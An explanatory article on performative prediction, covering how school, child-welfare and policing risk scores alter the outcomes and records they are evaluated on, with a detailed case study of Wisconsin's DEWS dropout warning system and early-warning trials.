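# When risk predictions change the outcomes they predict in schools, child welfare and policing

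## How a risk score can change the outcome it predicts

A risk score is a model's estimate of how likely a person or place is to have a given bad outcome. Public agencies use risk scores to decide where to send limited staff and money. School districts score pupils on their chance of leaving without graduating, child-welfare offices score families named in reports of maltreatment, and police departments score city blocks on the chance of a burglary. Criminal courts use them too, and over 60% of the US population lives in places where risk scores inform decisions about defendants awaiting trial, according to Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*.

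An agency obtains a risk score to act on it, for example through tutoring, an investigation or a patrol. This intervention can change what happens next or what the agency records about it. A performative prediction is one whose use changes the outcomes or data it is about. It is self-negating if it makes the predicted outcome less likely, usually because it brings help, and self-fulfilling if it makes that outcome more likely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would alter the activity it forecast. Risk scores add a further complication because the agency later tests and retrains them on records that its own actions have shaped.

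### From past cases to a score, and back again

Suppose a district wants to predict which of its thirteen-year-olds will drop out. It starts with pupils who were thirteen some years ago, and for each one it collects features, which are facts known at the time, such as absences, grades and suspensions. It also collects a label, the recorded outcome used to train and test a model, which here is whether the pupil graduated. A statistical program then fits the model, a formula that uses adjustable numbers called parameters to turn the features into a probability of dropping out. The program sets the parameters so that the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The formula can be as simple as a regression on a few columns of school data. The district applies it to this year's thirteen-year-olds to give each a probability between 0 and 1.

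A risk score affects a person only through what someone decides to do in response. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. The agency picks a cut-off and flags everyone above it. A counsellor, caseworker or judge then decides what to do, and is often free to disregard the flag. The outcome later enters the records as a new label, and the agency retrains the model on data that now include people the model has already scored.

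Studies of these systems often use two measures of accuracy. Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed rates. If dropout scores are calibrated, about 30% of pupils with a score of 0.3 drop out. AUC ("area under the curve") is the chance that a random case with the outcome gets a higher risk score than a random case without it, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every pupil's score would leave it unchanged but would make calibrated scores too low.

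Both measures compare scores with labels, but labels often don't record what the agency wants to know. A school deciding whom to tutor wants to know the untreated risk (also called counterfactual or baseline risk), which is the probability of the outcome if the agency did not intervene. Raji and colleagues write this as E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without the intervention for a person with features X. Nobody can observe the untreated outcome of a pupil who received tutoring, but a randomised trial can estimate the untreated risk for groups. A lottery decides who is offered tutoring, so the two groups are otherwise the same on average, and the dropout rate among pupils who were not selected estimates the untreated risk.

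The gap between label and untreated risk can exist before the agency deploys a model. Past pupils' labels reflect whatever help the school offered at the time. If the school has since introduced a programme that works, a model trained on the older records will overestimate how many of today's pupils will drop out. Researchers call these outdated estimates "zombie predictions".

Once a risk score is in use, it can change its own data in four ways. The intervention can change the outcome. It can also change whether anyone records the outcome. The agency's own decision can serve as the label. Finally, the people scored and the staff who read the scores can react to them. Several of these often happen at once, and some can raise the measured accuracy while others lower it.

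### When the intervention changes the outcome

Suppose 1,000 flagged pupils have a 30% risk of dropping out without help, and each gets a score of 0.30. Without help, 300 would drop out, but the school's help prevents a third of those dropouts, so 200 leave. An analyst who checks the calibration finds that 20% of pupils with a score of 0.30 dropped out and reports that the score is 10 percentage points too high, although it was correct about the risk without help. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2023) uses American school warning systems to make the same point, that an accurate warning looks wrong when the help succeeds.

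Effective help also lowers the AUC, so the score looks worse the better the programme works. If there are also 1,000 unflagged pupils with a 10% risk, of whom 100 drop out, the AUC of the flag across all 2,000 pupils is 0.66 before any help. It falls to 0.60 after help has averted a third of the dropouts in the flagged group. If help averted two thirds of them, 100 pupils would drop out from each group and the AUC would be 0.50, the same as a coin toss.

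If a score predicts that 30% of 1,000 flagged pupils will drop out, and 200 do so after receiving help, an analyst cannot simply add 10 points to the observed 20% to recover the risk without help. The help may not have caused the difference. The true risk may have been 20% all along, in which case the score was wrong and the help had no effect. Or the risk may have been 15%, and being pulled out of class for special sessions led another 50 pupils to drop out. The district's records would be identical in all these cases.

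Random assignment can separate them. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning the predictions themselves at random and comparing the outcomes. Comparing people whom an expert flagged with people whom the expert passed over will not do, since the expert chose them for their features. If a fraction a of one group and a fraction b of the other have the outcome, the number of cases needed in each group, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

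N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²].

For dropout rates of 30% and 20% this gives 144 pupils per group. That is a bare minimum, because the expected difference would only just reach significance and about half of such trials would miss it. If the help cut dropout only from 30% to 28%, the formula would give nearly 4,000 per group, more pupils than many districts have in a year.

Interventions can also do harm, which may make a score look better than it is. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that reserves radiotherapy for the cancer patients with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the shortest predicted survival, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond best to it. These patients now die sooner, the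 gap in survival between the two groups widens, and the model separates them at least as well as before.

The same paper shows how to interpret a change in AUC in a simplified setting with one yes-or-no feature and a past policy of treating everybody or nobody. Suppose an agency that used to help no one starts helping people with high scores. A fall in AUC then means that the new policy did good, and a rise means that it did harm. If the agency used to help everyone and now helps only high scorers, a fall means harm and a rise means good, because the people whose outcomes change are the low scorers who lost help. Readers of a monitoring report therefore can't tell from the AUC whether using the score helped anyone unless they also know the previous policy.

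A model retrained on the 200 dropouts will give the next similar pupils a score of 0.20, and if the cut-off is 0.25, they will get no help. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, lists this underestimation of risk as the typical fault of self-negating loops and overestimation as the typical fault of self-fulfilling loops.

### When the intervention changes the record

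An agency finds more cases when it looks harder for them. A detection effect is a change that an intervention causes in how often an event is recorded, as distinct from how often it happens.

Suppose an agency investigates every family in one group of 1,000 and none in another, and 100 children come to harm in each group. If 80% of harm is recorded when the agency investigates, and only 20% when it doesn't, through a teacher or a doctor, the records will contain 80 cases from the investigated group and 20 from the other. The investigated families will appear four times as dangerous, although the rate of harm is the same in both groups. This would happen even if the agency had divided the families by the first letter of their surname.

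These figures are invented, like those for the pupils, but it is instructive to set the two examples side by side.

| | Cases per 1,000, flagged or investigated | Cases per 1,000, others | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, no help given | 300 | 100 | 0.66 |
| Dropout, help averts a third | 200 | 100 | 0.60 |
| Dropout, help averts two thirds | 100 | 100 | 0.50 |
| Harm that happened | 100 | 100 | 0.50 |
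| Harm on record | 80 | 20 | 0.66 |

A worthless division of families has the same AUC, to two decimal places, as the informative school score had before anyone acted on it. After the school acts, the score's AUC falls below that of the worthless division.

Both effects can also occur at once. Suppose the investigations halve the harm to children in the investigated group, from 100 cases to 50. If 80% of those cases are detected, the records contain 40, still twice the 20 recorded for the other group. The investigated families therefore appear more dangerous in the data, although they are now safer than the others. The same problem arises in policing, because a patrol may deter some offences and record others that nobody would have reported.

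In some settings, the decision about a person determines whether the outcome is observed. A court never learns whether a defendant it kept in jail would have returned for trial. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels, and *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that it can mislead retraining badly. The paper constructs a population in which everybody has the outcome, nine tenths of people belong to one category and one tenth to another, and the model reveals outcomes only in the smaller category. Training on full data would set the model's single parameter to zero, the right answer. Retraining on the visible tenth moves it to the top of its permitted range, as far from zero as it can go, even though the model's predictions don't influence people in this example. The paper's remedy is to assume the worst about the missing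 labels within known limits, which keeps retraining within a bounded distance of the right answer. The bound tightens as the agency sees more labels or can set narrower limits.

### Decisions that serve as labels, and reactions to being scored

Some of the outcomes that risk scores predict are people's decisions. For example, an agency and a court place a child in foster care, and an officer makes an arrest. If the people making these decisions have seen the score, it helps determine the outcome it is meant to predict.

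Suppose 2,000 families are in equal danger and half of them, chosen at random, are given a high score and the rest a low one. Caseworkers who would otherwise have removed children from 5% of the families do so in 6% of those with high scores and 4% of those with low ones. The records show 60 removals in the high-score group and 40 in the low-score group, so the random score appears to have some predictive value. Here the score changes the number of removals itself, whereas a detection effect changes how many existing cases are found. In the surname example, 100 children in each group had come to harm whether or not anybody noticed, and a better survey could in principle have found them. A score will look more accurate than it is if staff lean towards it, and less accurate if they distrust it and lean the other way.

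People with a stake in the result may also change the features that the model uses. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a family that buys books after learning that a model of school success counts the books at home. Computer scientists study such behaviour as strategic classification. The purchase changes the child's score but not the child's prospects, so the number of books becomes a weaker predictor of school success and the model appears less accurate. A pupil who starts attending because the model counts absences also changes a feature, but may do better at school as a result, which is closer to what the school wanted.

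Staff also react to scores, sometimes by ignoring them. Liu and colleagues mention a large pilot study in which randomly chosen caseworkers received a tool for matching jobseekers to employment programmes and largely ignored it. A score that staff ignore keeps its accuracy because it changes nobody's outcome. In a simplified setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is well calibrated both on historical data and on data collected while it guides treatment has not changed outcomes and is useless for decisions. Steady calibration after launch, which agencies tend to present as good news, may only mean that nobody is using the score or that the help it triggers does not work.

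### The formal definitions

The mathematical study of these effects dates from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*. Write θ for the parameters of a model. Ordinary machine learning assumes that cases come from one fixed distribution whatever the model. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives for each model the distribution of features and labels that results from deploying it. They then define the performative risk of a model as its expected error on the data that it brings about:

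PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

Here Z is a case, consisting of its features and its label, and ℓ is a penalty for error, such as the squared difference between score and label. ("Risk" here means expected error, not the risk of dropping out.) The parameters affect both the scores and the data. An agency can therefore lower its performative risk by fitting the present data better, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or by shifting people towards outcomes that are easier to predict, which they call steering.

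A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it has the lowest error on the data that it brings about itself, so that retraining on those data returns the same model:

θ_PO minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)] with Z drawn from D(θ);

θ_PS minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)] with Z drawn from D(θ_PS).

An agency can check whether a model is stable with the data it already has, but to check whether the model is optimal, it would need to know what would have happened under models it never deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data these models generate never contradict them. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that a stable model can be far from optimal.

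Suppose the flagged pupils get help in proportion to their score, so that a score of p leads to a dropout rate of 0.30 − p/3. A score of 0.30, the untreated risk, leads to a rate of 20%, as before. The stable score is 0.225, because 22.5% of the pupils then leave. It is calibrated, but it leads to 25 more dropouts per thousand pupils than the score of 0.30, which looked wrong. The optimal score under squared error is 0.28, at which about 20.7% leave. This score is miscalibrated by about 7 points but has a smaller expected error than the stable score (0.169 against 0.174), because an outcome that happens to about a fifth of pupils is easier to predict than one that happens to nearly a quarter.

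An optimal model does not guarantee a good result either. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a feature X is +1 or −1, the score is 1/2 + θX, and the chance of the outcome is 1/2 + μX + εθX, where ε measures how strongly the score feeds back. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ = 0.2, ε = 0.25 and the outcome is a bad one, the stable model gives the group with X = +1 a score of 77%, and 77% of them have the outcome. The optimal model gives them a score of 90%, and 80% have the outcome. Expected squared error can be lower when outcomes are nearly certain, whether those outcomes are good or bad.

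In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that at least one forecast will still come true after people act on it if the outcome responds continuously to the forecast. Cut-offs break that condition because the outcome jumps at the cut-off. Suppose that pupils with a predicted dropout risk of 25% or more get help, and that help lowers their dropout rate from 30% to 20%. Any prediction below 25% is then too low and any prediction of 25% or more is too high, so no prediction comes true.

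Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that randomising between scores restores calibration even in such cases. At the school, half the pupils would get a score just under 0.25 and half a score of exactly 0.25. On average 25% would leave, so a test too coarse to separate the two scores would detect no miscalibration. But chance would decide which pupils got help. In Perdomo's own example, the calibrated predictor's expected error is within a vanishingly small margin of the largest possible.

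Kim and Perdomo study outcome performativity, a narrower case that fits schools well. A person's features stay fixed, and the outcome depends only on those features and the prediction or decision the person receives. A function p\*(x, ŷ) gives the probability of the outcome for features x and decision ŷ. For the flagged pupils, p\*(x, no help) is 0.30, the untreated risk, and p\*(x, help) is 0.20. Anyone who knew this function could choose the best decision for each pupil under any goal, whether accurate forecasts or more graduates. Kim and Perdomo prove that data from randomly assigned decisions are enough to learn a workable substitute for the function.

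The framework leaves out strategic changes to features. It also treats each person separately, but Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a real school has finite resources, so tutoring one pupil may leave less for another. Nor does the notation distinguish between harm that occurs and harm that is recorded. If the outcome in the formula is recorded harm, the surname example gives p\* values of 0.08 with an investigation and 0.02 without, the same values it would give if investigations quadrupled the harm itself. An agency that wants to tell actual harm from recorded harm therefore needs a second source of information about the harm.

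Research over the past six years has been mostly mathematical. According to *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026), most papers have been about stable models and how to reach them. Recent results also cover strong feedback, including a proof in Hardt's *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) that suitably adjusted retraining can still reach a stable model. There is much less evidence about real distribution maps. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has collected one by deploying a series of models and recording what followed. Researchers instead invent formulas or add a simulated reaction to an ordinary dataset. The basic theory also assumes that people have finished reacting before the next model is deployed, but a school district that flags thirteen-year-olds waits about five years to learn who graduated. A field trial that gives a score to some offices and withholds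 it from others observes the map at only two points, which is far too few to find an optimal model but can be enough to learn whether the score changed anything.

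## Wisconsin's dropout score

In 2012 Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction launched the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), which estimated each middle-school pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. About 90% of the state's pupils did so, one of the highest rates in the country, but the rate varied widely by race. In 2022, 94% of White pupils graduated on time, compared with 82% of Hispanic and 71% of Black pupils. These figures come from *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), a summary of reporting on DEWS by The Markup, a news organisation. According to the summary, the department had first asked for $20 million in grants for struggling districts, but turned to prediction after Governor Scott Walker cut the grants along with nearly $800 million of other school funding.

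The state kept the scores and later shared them with outside researchers. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues used them in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023), the first large study of whether a school warning system raises graduation rates.

### From school records to a coloured label

Each year the department scored pupils in grades 6 to 9 (roughly ages 11 to 15) using records from the year before. The models used over 40 features. Many described the pupil, including attendance, state test results, suspensions, changes of school, disability, race, sex and whether the family's income was low enough for free or reduced-price lunch. Others described the pupil's year group, including its size, average test scores and percentage of non-White pupils.

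A DEWS score estimates a pupil's chance of graduating within four years of starting high school, so a low score means a high risk of dropping out. A score of 60 out of 100 means that 60% of similar pupils in earlier years graduated on time, according to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's guidance for schools, *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*.

The department attached a margin of error to each score, about 0.03 for almost all pupils. It labeled pupils high risk if their score plus the margin was below 0.785, low risk if their score minus the margin was above 0.785, and moderate risk otherwise. In practice, high risk meant a score under about 0.755 and low risk a score over about 0.815. A pupil with a predicted 75% chance of graduating could therefore be labeled high risk. About 11% of pupils were labeled high risk and 6% moderate risk.

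School staff could log on to a state website and see the red, yellow or green labels next to pupils' names. High school counsellors used them mainly to decide which incoming ninth-graders to look at first. The department recommended starting with the high-risk group, but it did not require schools to look at the scores or act on them, and schools could set their own cut-off. Login records from 2018 to 2021 show that staff in about two thirds of districts visited the site at least once a year.

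Clune and Jared Knowles, who had built DEWS, describe the limits of this arrangement in *Delivery of State-provided Predictive Analytics to Schools* (2016). The department could supply data, guides and training but could do little else to get a school to act, and the link between a score and any particular form of help was weak. Schools also had their own lists of struggling pupils, which did not always match the state's.

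The department trained new models every year for each grade, using the five most recent cohorts whose graduation outcomes it knew. The eighth-grade model for 2020–21, for example, used data on pupils who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. Scores were first available in 2013–14, and that year's eighth-graders were due to graduate in 2018. By the same rule, they entered the training data for the 2018–19 model as one of its five cohorts. Scored pupils made up three of the five cohorts in 2020–21 and all five in 2022–23. From then on, the eighth-grade model was trained only on pupils whose schools had been able to see their scores.

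Perdomo and colleagues studied scores from 2013–14 to 2016–17, which came from models trained on the outcomes of pupils whose schools had no DEWS scores to act on. The scores therefore roughly estimate what would have happened without DEWS. They don't estimate what would have happened without any help, because schools had always helped some of their pupils.

### The right order but pessimistic numbers

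The evaluation covers about 215,000 pupils in four cohorts, due to graduate between 2018 and 2021. Nearly 97% of pupils labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate-risk and just under 70% of those labelled high-risk. The AUC was 0.80, below Knowles's early estimate of 0.86.

The scores ranked pupils sensibly but underestimated their chances of graduating across the whole range, especially for White pupils. White pupils with a score of about 0.35 graduated about 80% of the time. Non-White pupils with the same graduation rate had scores closer to 0.6. The scores were about 45 percentage points too low for these White pupils and about 20 points too low for these non-White pupils.

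Perdomo and colleagues call this miscalibration benign for ranking, because pupils with higher scores did graduate more often and schools mostly care about the order. However, it distorts the ranking between groups. Suppose a school has one tutoring place left and two pupils who each have an 80% chance of graduating, a White pupil with a score of 0.35 and a Black pupil with a score of 0.6. A school that goes by the score would give the place to the White pupil. Because the scores were more accurate for non-White pupils, these pupils would wait longer for help than White pupils at equal risk. Pupils with disabilities and pupils from low-income families were at the same disadvantage. It is unclear whether this affected who graduated.

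The Markup judged the accuracy of DEWS more harshly, reporting that the system was wrong nearly three quarters of the time when it predicted that a pupil would not graduate, and wrong more often for Black and Hispanic pupils. The first figure treats a high-risk label as a prediction that a pupil will not graduate, but pupils with up to about a 75% chance of graduating get that label. It would also count as errors any pupils who graduated because the warning brought them help. The racial gap in errors can exist even if the scores are better calibrated for non-White pupils. If a larger share of Black pupils than White pupils have low scores, a larger share of Black graduates will have been labelled high-risk, even if their scores match actual graduation rates more closely.

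### Comparing pupils on either side of the cut-off

In a statement quoted by PBS Wisconsin, the department said it wanted DEWS to use the past to predict the future "in order to change course in the present". A working high-risk label should therefore be self-negating, meaning that it makes a pupil more likely to graduate than a moderate-risk label would.

Perdomo and colleagues tested this with a regression discontinuity, which compares cases just above and just below a cut-off to estimate the effect of crossing it. Comparing the graduation rates of the two whole groups would not work, because high-risk pupils, who graduated at least 13 percentage points less often than moderate-risk pupils, were in more trouble to begin with. Pupils with scores of 0.754 and 0.756 have almost the same prospects, and which side of the cut-off each falls on is close to chance, but the first is labelled high-risk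 and the second moderate-risk. If the high-risk label brings effective help, pupils just below the cut-off should graduate more often than those just above it, despite their slightly worse scores.

The researchers first restricted the data to districts whose staff logged on at least once a year. They then kept only the pupils whose score plus margin was within 0.01 of 0.785, which left 1,888 of them. Even in so narrow a band, graduation may rise with the score, and a plain comparison of averages would mix up this slope with the effect of the label. So they fitted one straight line to the pupils below the cut-off and another to those above it, and measured the gap between the lines at the cut-off itself. A single regression does all of this:

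Y = α + τH + γ(u − 0.785) + βH(u − 0.785).

Y is 1 if the pupil graduated on time and 0 otherwise, u is the score plus the margin, and H is 1 if the pupil has the high-risk label and 0 otherwise. The slope is γ above the cut-off and γ + β below it. The jump, τ, is the effect of the label on pupils at the cut-off.

The method would mislead if someone could move pupils across the line. The researchers found no bunching of scores on either side, and pupils on the two sides were similar in attendance, race, family income and disability. They repeated the analysis with narrower and wider bands of scores, for subgroups, and for the line between low and moderate risk.

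| Change of label | Pupils in the comparison | Effect on graduation, points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high, main estimate | 1,888 | +4.8 | −2.0 to 11.6 |
| Moderate to high, band half as wide | 952 | +5.7 | −4.0 to 15.5 |
| Moderate to high, band twice as wide | 3,461 | +2.4 | −2.5 to 7.3 |
| Moderate to high, non-White pupils | 1,086 | +1.8 | −7.0 to 10.7 |
| Moderate to high, free or reduced-price lunch | 1,476 | +2.8 | −5.0 to 10.6 |
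| Low to moderate, main estimate | 2,746 | +2.2 | −2.7 to 7.1 |

An effect of 4.8 points would be substantial, about the difference in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. But the interval includes zero, so the label may have had no effect. The main estimate makes it unlikely that the label raised graduation by more than about 12 points, or lowered it by more than 2, for the average pupil near the line. A looser 75% interval runs from 0.8 to 8.7 points and excludes zero, which is weak evidence of a benefit. However, the estimate halves when the band doubles.

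To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 4.8 points at the usual significance level, the study would have needed roughly four times as many pupils near the line, or about 16 cohorts instead of four. The state could not have produced that much data quickly.

The estimate also measures the effect of the label, not of the tutoring or counselling it was supposed to bring. The jump at 0.785 would shrink if a district logged on once a year and did nothing with the list, or if it used a different cut-off. If the high-risk label led to extra help for only one pupil in four, an average effect of 4.8 points would mean an average gain of about 19 points for the pupils who got the help. If the true effect was zero, the help may have failed or never arrived. Clune and Knowles had proposed a dashboard in which schools would record the help they gave each pupil, which would have made it easier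 to tell which had happened.

### Did help make the scores look pessimistic?

The models were trained on data from pupils who came before DEWS, and later pupils graduated more often than the models predicted. This miscalibration could in principle be a sign of success, because effective help would raise graduation rates above the predictions. Perdomo and colleagues do not test that explanation. Their figures allow a rough check, but what follows is inference.

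The estimated effect of the high-risk label is too small to explain the gaps between predicted and actual graduation rates. Help would have had to add 45 percentage points to the chances of White pupils with a score of 0.35 to explain why they graduated 80% of the time. That is more than nine times the label's estimated effect of 4.8 points and nearly four times the top of its 95% interval. An effect of 4.8 points would have raised their graduation rate from 35% to about 40%. For non-White pupils with a score of 0.6, the 20-point gap is about four times the estimate.

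However, the regression discontinuity measures the effect only near the cut-off, and a score of 0.35 is far below it. Schools that worked up from the bottom of the list may have given the lowest-scoring pupils far more attention. Graduation rates near the cut-off were only slightly higher than the scores predicted. Pupils labelled moderate risk there had scores of around 0.785, and 83% of them graduated, a gap of 4 or 5 points that help could plausibly have produced. Help could explain the whole pattern only if its effect grew from a few points at the cut-off to 45 points among the lowest-scoring White pupils. This seems unlikely, because randomised trials of other warning systems have found little effect beyond a small fall in chronic absence.

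The difference between groups also counts somewhat against the explanation. Staff logged on slightly more often in districts with lower graduation rates and larger Black populations, but the scores were most pessimistic for White pupils. If acting on the scores had caused the gap, one would expect them to be more pessimistic for Black pupils than for White pupils. However, logging on correlated only weakly with the Black share of the population (0.08) and the graduation rate (−0.16), and schools in richer districts may have been able to give each flagged pupil more help.

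The AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.80, but the same features could still predict dropout better than the old models did. Perdomo and colleagues trained a new model on those features, using 80% of the same pupils, and it had an AUC of 0.862 on the remaining 20%. Successful help lowers the AUC by making dropout harder to predict, but that would have lowered the new model's AUC too. The comparison gives the new model a slight advantage, because it was tested on pupils from the same cohorts it was trained on, while DEWS made predictions for pupils several years younger than those in its training data.

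The researchers also looked for effects away from the cut-off. They gave a second new model the original DEWS score and label as extra features. If the scores had changed outcomes, adding them might improve the predictions even with all the other features included. The AUC rose only from 0.862 to 0.863. However, this test works only if pupils with the same features received different scores, and in Wisconsin that happened only because the models changed slightly from year to year. The test could therefore have missed a large effect. For example, if a school helps every pupil with poor attendance and low marks because DEWS flags them, a model will simply learn that such pupils do better than they used to.

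Several other things could have made the scores too low. Wisconsin's overall graduation rate rose from 87% in 2010–11 to 90% in 2019–20, according to the National Center for Education Statistics' *Public high school 4-year adjusted cohort graduation rate (ACGR)* (2022). Spread evenly across pupils, that 3-point rise would explain very little. If the whole rise had occurred among the 11% of pupils in the high-risk group, it would have raised their rate by about 27 points, still well short of 45. By the same arithmetic, help that raised every high-risk pupil's chance of graduating by 27 points would account for the state's entire rise over those nine years. Some states also changed their diploma requirements during the pandemic, and two of the four cohorts were due to graduate in 2020 and 2021. If Wisconsin was among those states, weaker pupils may have found it easier to finish.

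Wisconsin also replaced its state tests during these years, and the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction warned schools that adding the new exam widened the margins of error for preliminary scores in 2016–17. In its guide to the DEWS software, the department notes that test scores for the old and new pupils must be on the same scale, which is difficult when the two groups are many years apart.

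The way the department built the models may matter most. The software ranked candidate models by their AUC relative to running time. AUC doesn't measure calibration, so a model could rank first even if its probabilities were all too low. The software also had an option to copy the records of dropouts, the rarer group, to make the two groups closer in size. This can help a model identify dropouts, but it makes dropping out more common in the training data than in reality. Suppose 10% of pupils drop out and the software copies their records until they make up half of the training data. A pupil with an 80% chance of graduating (odds of 4 to 1) would then be given odds of 4 to 9, or a score of 0.31.

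That is very close to the 0.35 that White pupils with an 80% graduation rate received. But it is not known whether the department used the option, and copying alone does not explain the other scores. If copying were the only cause, only pupils with about a 97% chance of graduating would score 0.785, but 83% of the moderate-risk group graduated. The most likely explanation is a mixture of modelling choices and changes in the data, with help for pupils contributing a few points near the cut-off and an unknown amount at lower scores.

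Retraining the model would correct the error without showing what caused it. The new models that Perdomo and colleagues trained on these pupils were well calibrated, but they would have been whether the earlier error came from help, easier diplomas or bad modelling. Retraining would also flag fewer pupils if the cut-off stayed at 0.785. In a new model with all the features, only about 10% of pupils scored below 0.8, so the high-risk group would shrink from 11% of pupils to less than 10%, even if nobody's prospects had changed.

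### Choosing schools instead of pupils

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether Wisconsin needed a score for each pupil. They trained one model on everything known about the pupils and their surroundings, and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as average test scores, spending and local incomes. They tested both on about 40,000 other pupils. Of the 11% whom the full model rated most at risk, 61% graduated, compared with 68% for the model without individual data.

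The difference matters less if the aim is to choose whom to help. Suppose help adds 5 percentage points to the graduation chance of any pupil who is not already almost certain to graduate. Wisconsin has about 65,000 pupils per grade. Helping 11% of them, or roughly 7,150 pupils, would produce about 360 more graduates a year whichever list the state used, and would raise its graduation rate by about half a percentage point.

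School data predict dropout so well because Wisconsin's districts are sharply divided by income and race, and pupils at the same school tend to have similar chances of graduating. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts. Targeting schools rather than individual pupils would also allow help that can't be given to one pupil alone, such as smaller classes. *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report* (García Mathewson, 2023) quotes Perdomo calling this "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes".

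The argument depends on help working equally well for both groups. The regression discontinuity cannot confirm this, because it measured the effect on pupils with much better prospects than either group. Perdomo and colleagues suggest that pupils chosen according to their school might respond better, because their attendance and test scores are higher. But choosing this way neglects struggling pupils in successful schools. About 10% of the pupils in the test data were not on the school-based list even though the full model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating. The researchers also warn against applying the result to places with a different social geography, such as New York City.

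### Staff, pupils and the end of the scores

Todd Feathers's April 2023 investigation for The Markup drew on the department's unpublished research, ten years of district-level data and interviews with staff and pupils. The Markup also ran an informal survey, which 80 of the state's more than 400 districts answered, and 38% of those said they used DEWS. This is well below the two thirds that logged on each year, although the districts that answered may not be typical.

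Staff said they had received little training. Sara Croney, then superintendent of the Maple district, said the department "just handed us the data" and left schools to work out what it meant. The department's guide did not mention that race, sex and eligibility for free lunch were among the main features. In Racine, middle schools once used DEWS to choose pupils for a "Violence Free Zone" programme, which included sending disruptive pupils to a separate classroom. Such an intervention might make a high-risk label self-fulfilling if it reduced pupils' teaching time or marked them out as troublemakers.

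The Markup concluded that DEWS "may be negatively influencing how educators perceive students of color". Its evidence is testimony, and nobody measured whether a label changed a teacher's opinion of a pupil. The regression discontinuity results for non-White pupils near the cut-off do not rule out harm, since they are compatible with the label lowering graduation by 7 points or raising it by 10.

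Pupils who learned of the labels from reporters found them discouraging. Mia Townsend and Maurice Newton, two Black students at a high school near Milwaukee, wrote that they were shocked that DEWS used race, and Newton thought the words "high risk" would make struggling pupils less motivated. But many pupils had never heard of DEWS, so any harm the labels did to them would have come through the adults who saw the list.

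The Markup also reported, citing an early version of the Berkeley-led research by Perdomo and colleagues, that DEWS had no effect on graduation among high-risk pupils. That claim is stronger than the published result, which was consistent with both no effect and a useful benefit. The uncertainty mattered legally. García Mathewson reports that, according to lawyers at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, a public body may treat people differently by race only in a way narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Preventing dropout would qualify, but using race for that purpose is hard to defend if the system does not prevent dropout.

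The department rejected the charge of racism. Its spokesperson, Abigail Swetz, said that the analysis was "math that reflects our systems" and that the department needed tools like DEWS because the education system itself was systemically racist. She also told The Markup that it had misunderstood how DEWS worked, but did not explain what it had misunderstood.

In October 2023 the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction told district administrators that it was pausing DEWS and a similar system for college and career readiness while it explored tools that would meet schools' current needs. The scores disappeared from the website on 12 October. In August 2026 the department's website still listed the future of both systems as under evaluation, and the department advised schools there to rely on local data. The state withdrew the scores from every district on the same day, so there are no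 schools that kept them to use as a comparison. The first pupils to start high school after the withdrawal, in autumn 2024, are due to graduate in 2028.

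## Randomised trials of school warning systems, and Nevada's funding score

Every school in Wisconsin had scores, so there was no comparison group. At least two large trials in American high schools had one, because a lottery decided which schools adopted a warning system. Davis and Mac Iver (2022) report in *Overview and Evaluation of an Early Warning Indicator and Intervention System* that more than half of the country's public high schools use some form of early warning system.

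The systems in these trials are simpler than DEWS. They flag pupils who do badly on an indicator such as attendance or course grades, and don't combine the indicators into a probability of dropping out.

### Two trials in high schools

In *Getting students on track for graduation* (2017), Faria, Sorensen and colleagues tested the Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System (EWIMS) in 73 high schools in three Midwestern states. A lottery gave EWIMS to 37 schools, while the other 36 kept their usual ways of finding and supporting struggling pupils and could adopt EWIMS later. The trial covered 37,671 pupils in grades 9 and 10 (roughly ages 14 to 16) and lasted one school year. Staff in the EWIMS schools were supposed to flag pupils using records of attendance, suspensions, grades and credits, assign them to some form of help, and monitor how they responded.

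After a year, pupils in the EWIMS schools were less likely to be chronically absent (usually defined as missing at least a tenth of school days) or to have failed a course. The trial detected no effect on suspensions, grade point average or credits earned, according to *New Study Shows Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System Helps Get Students*, an announcement by the American Institutes for Research, which ran the trial.

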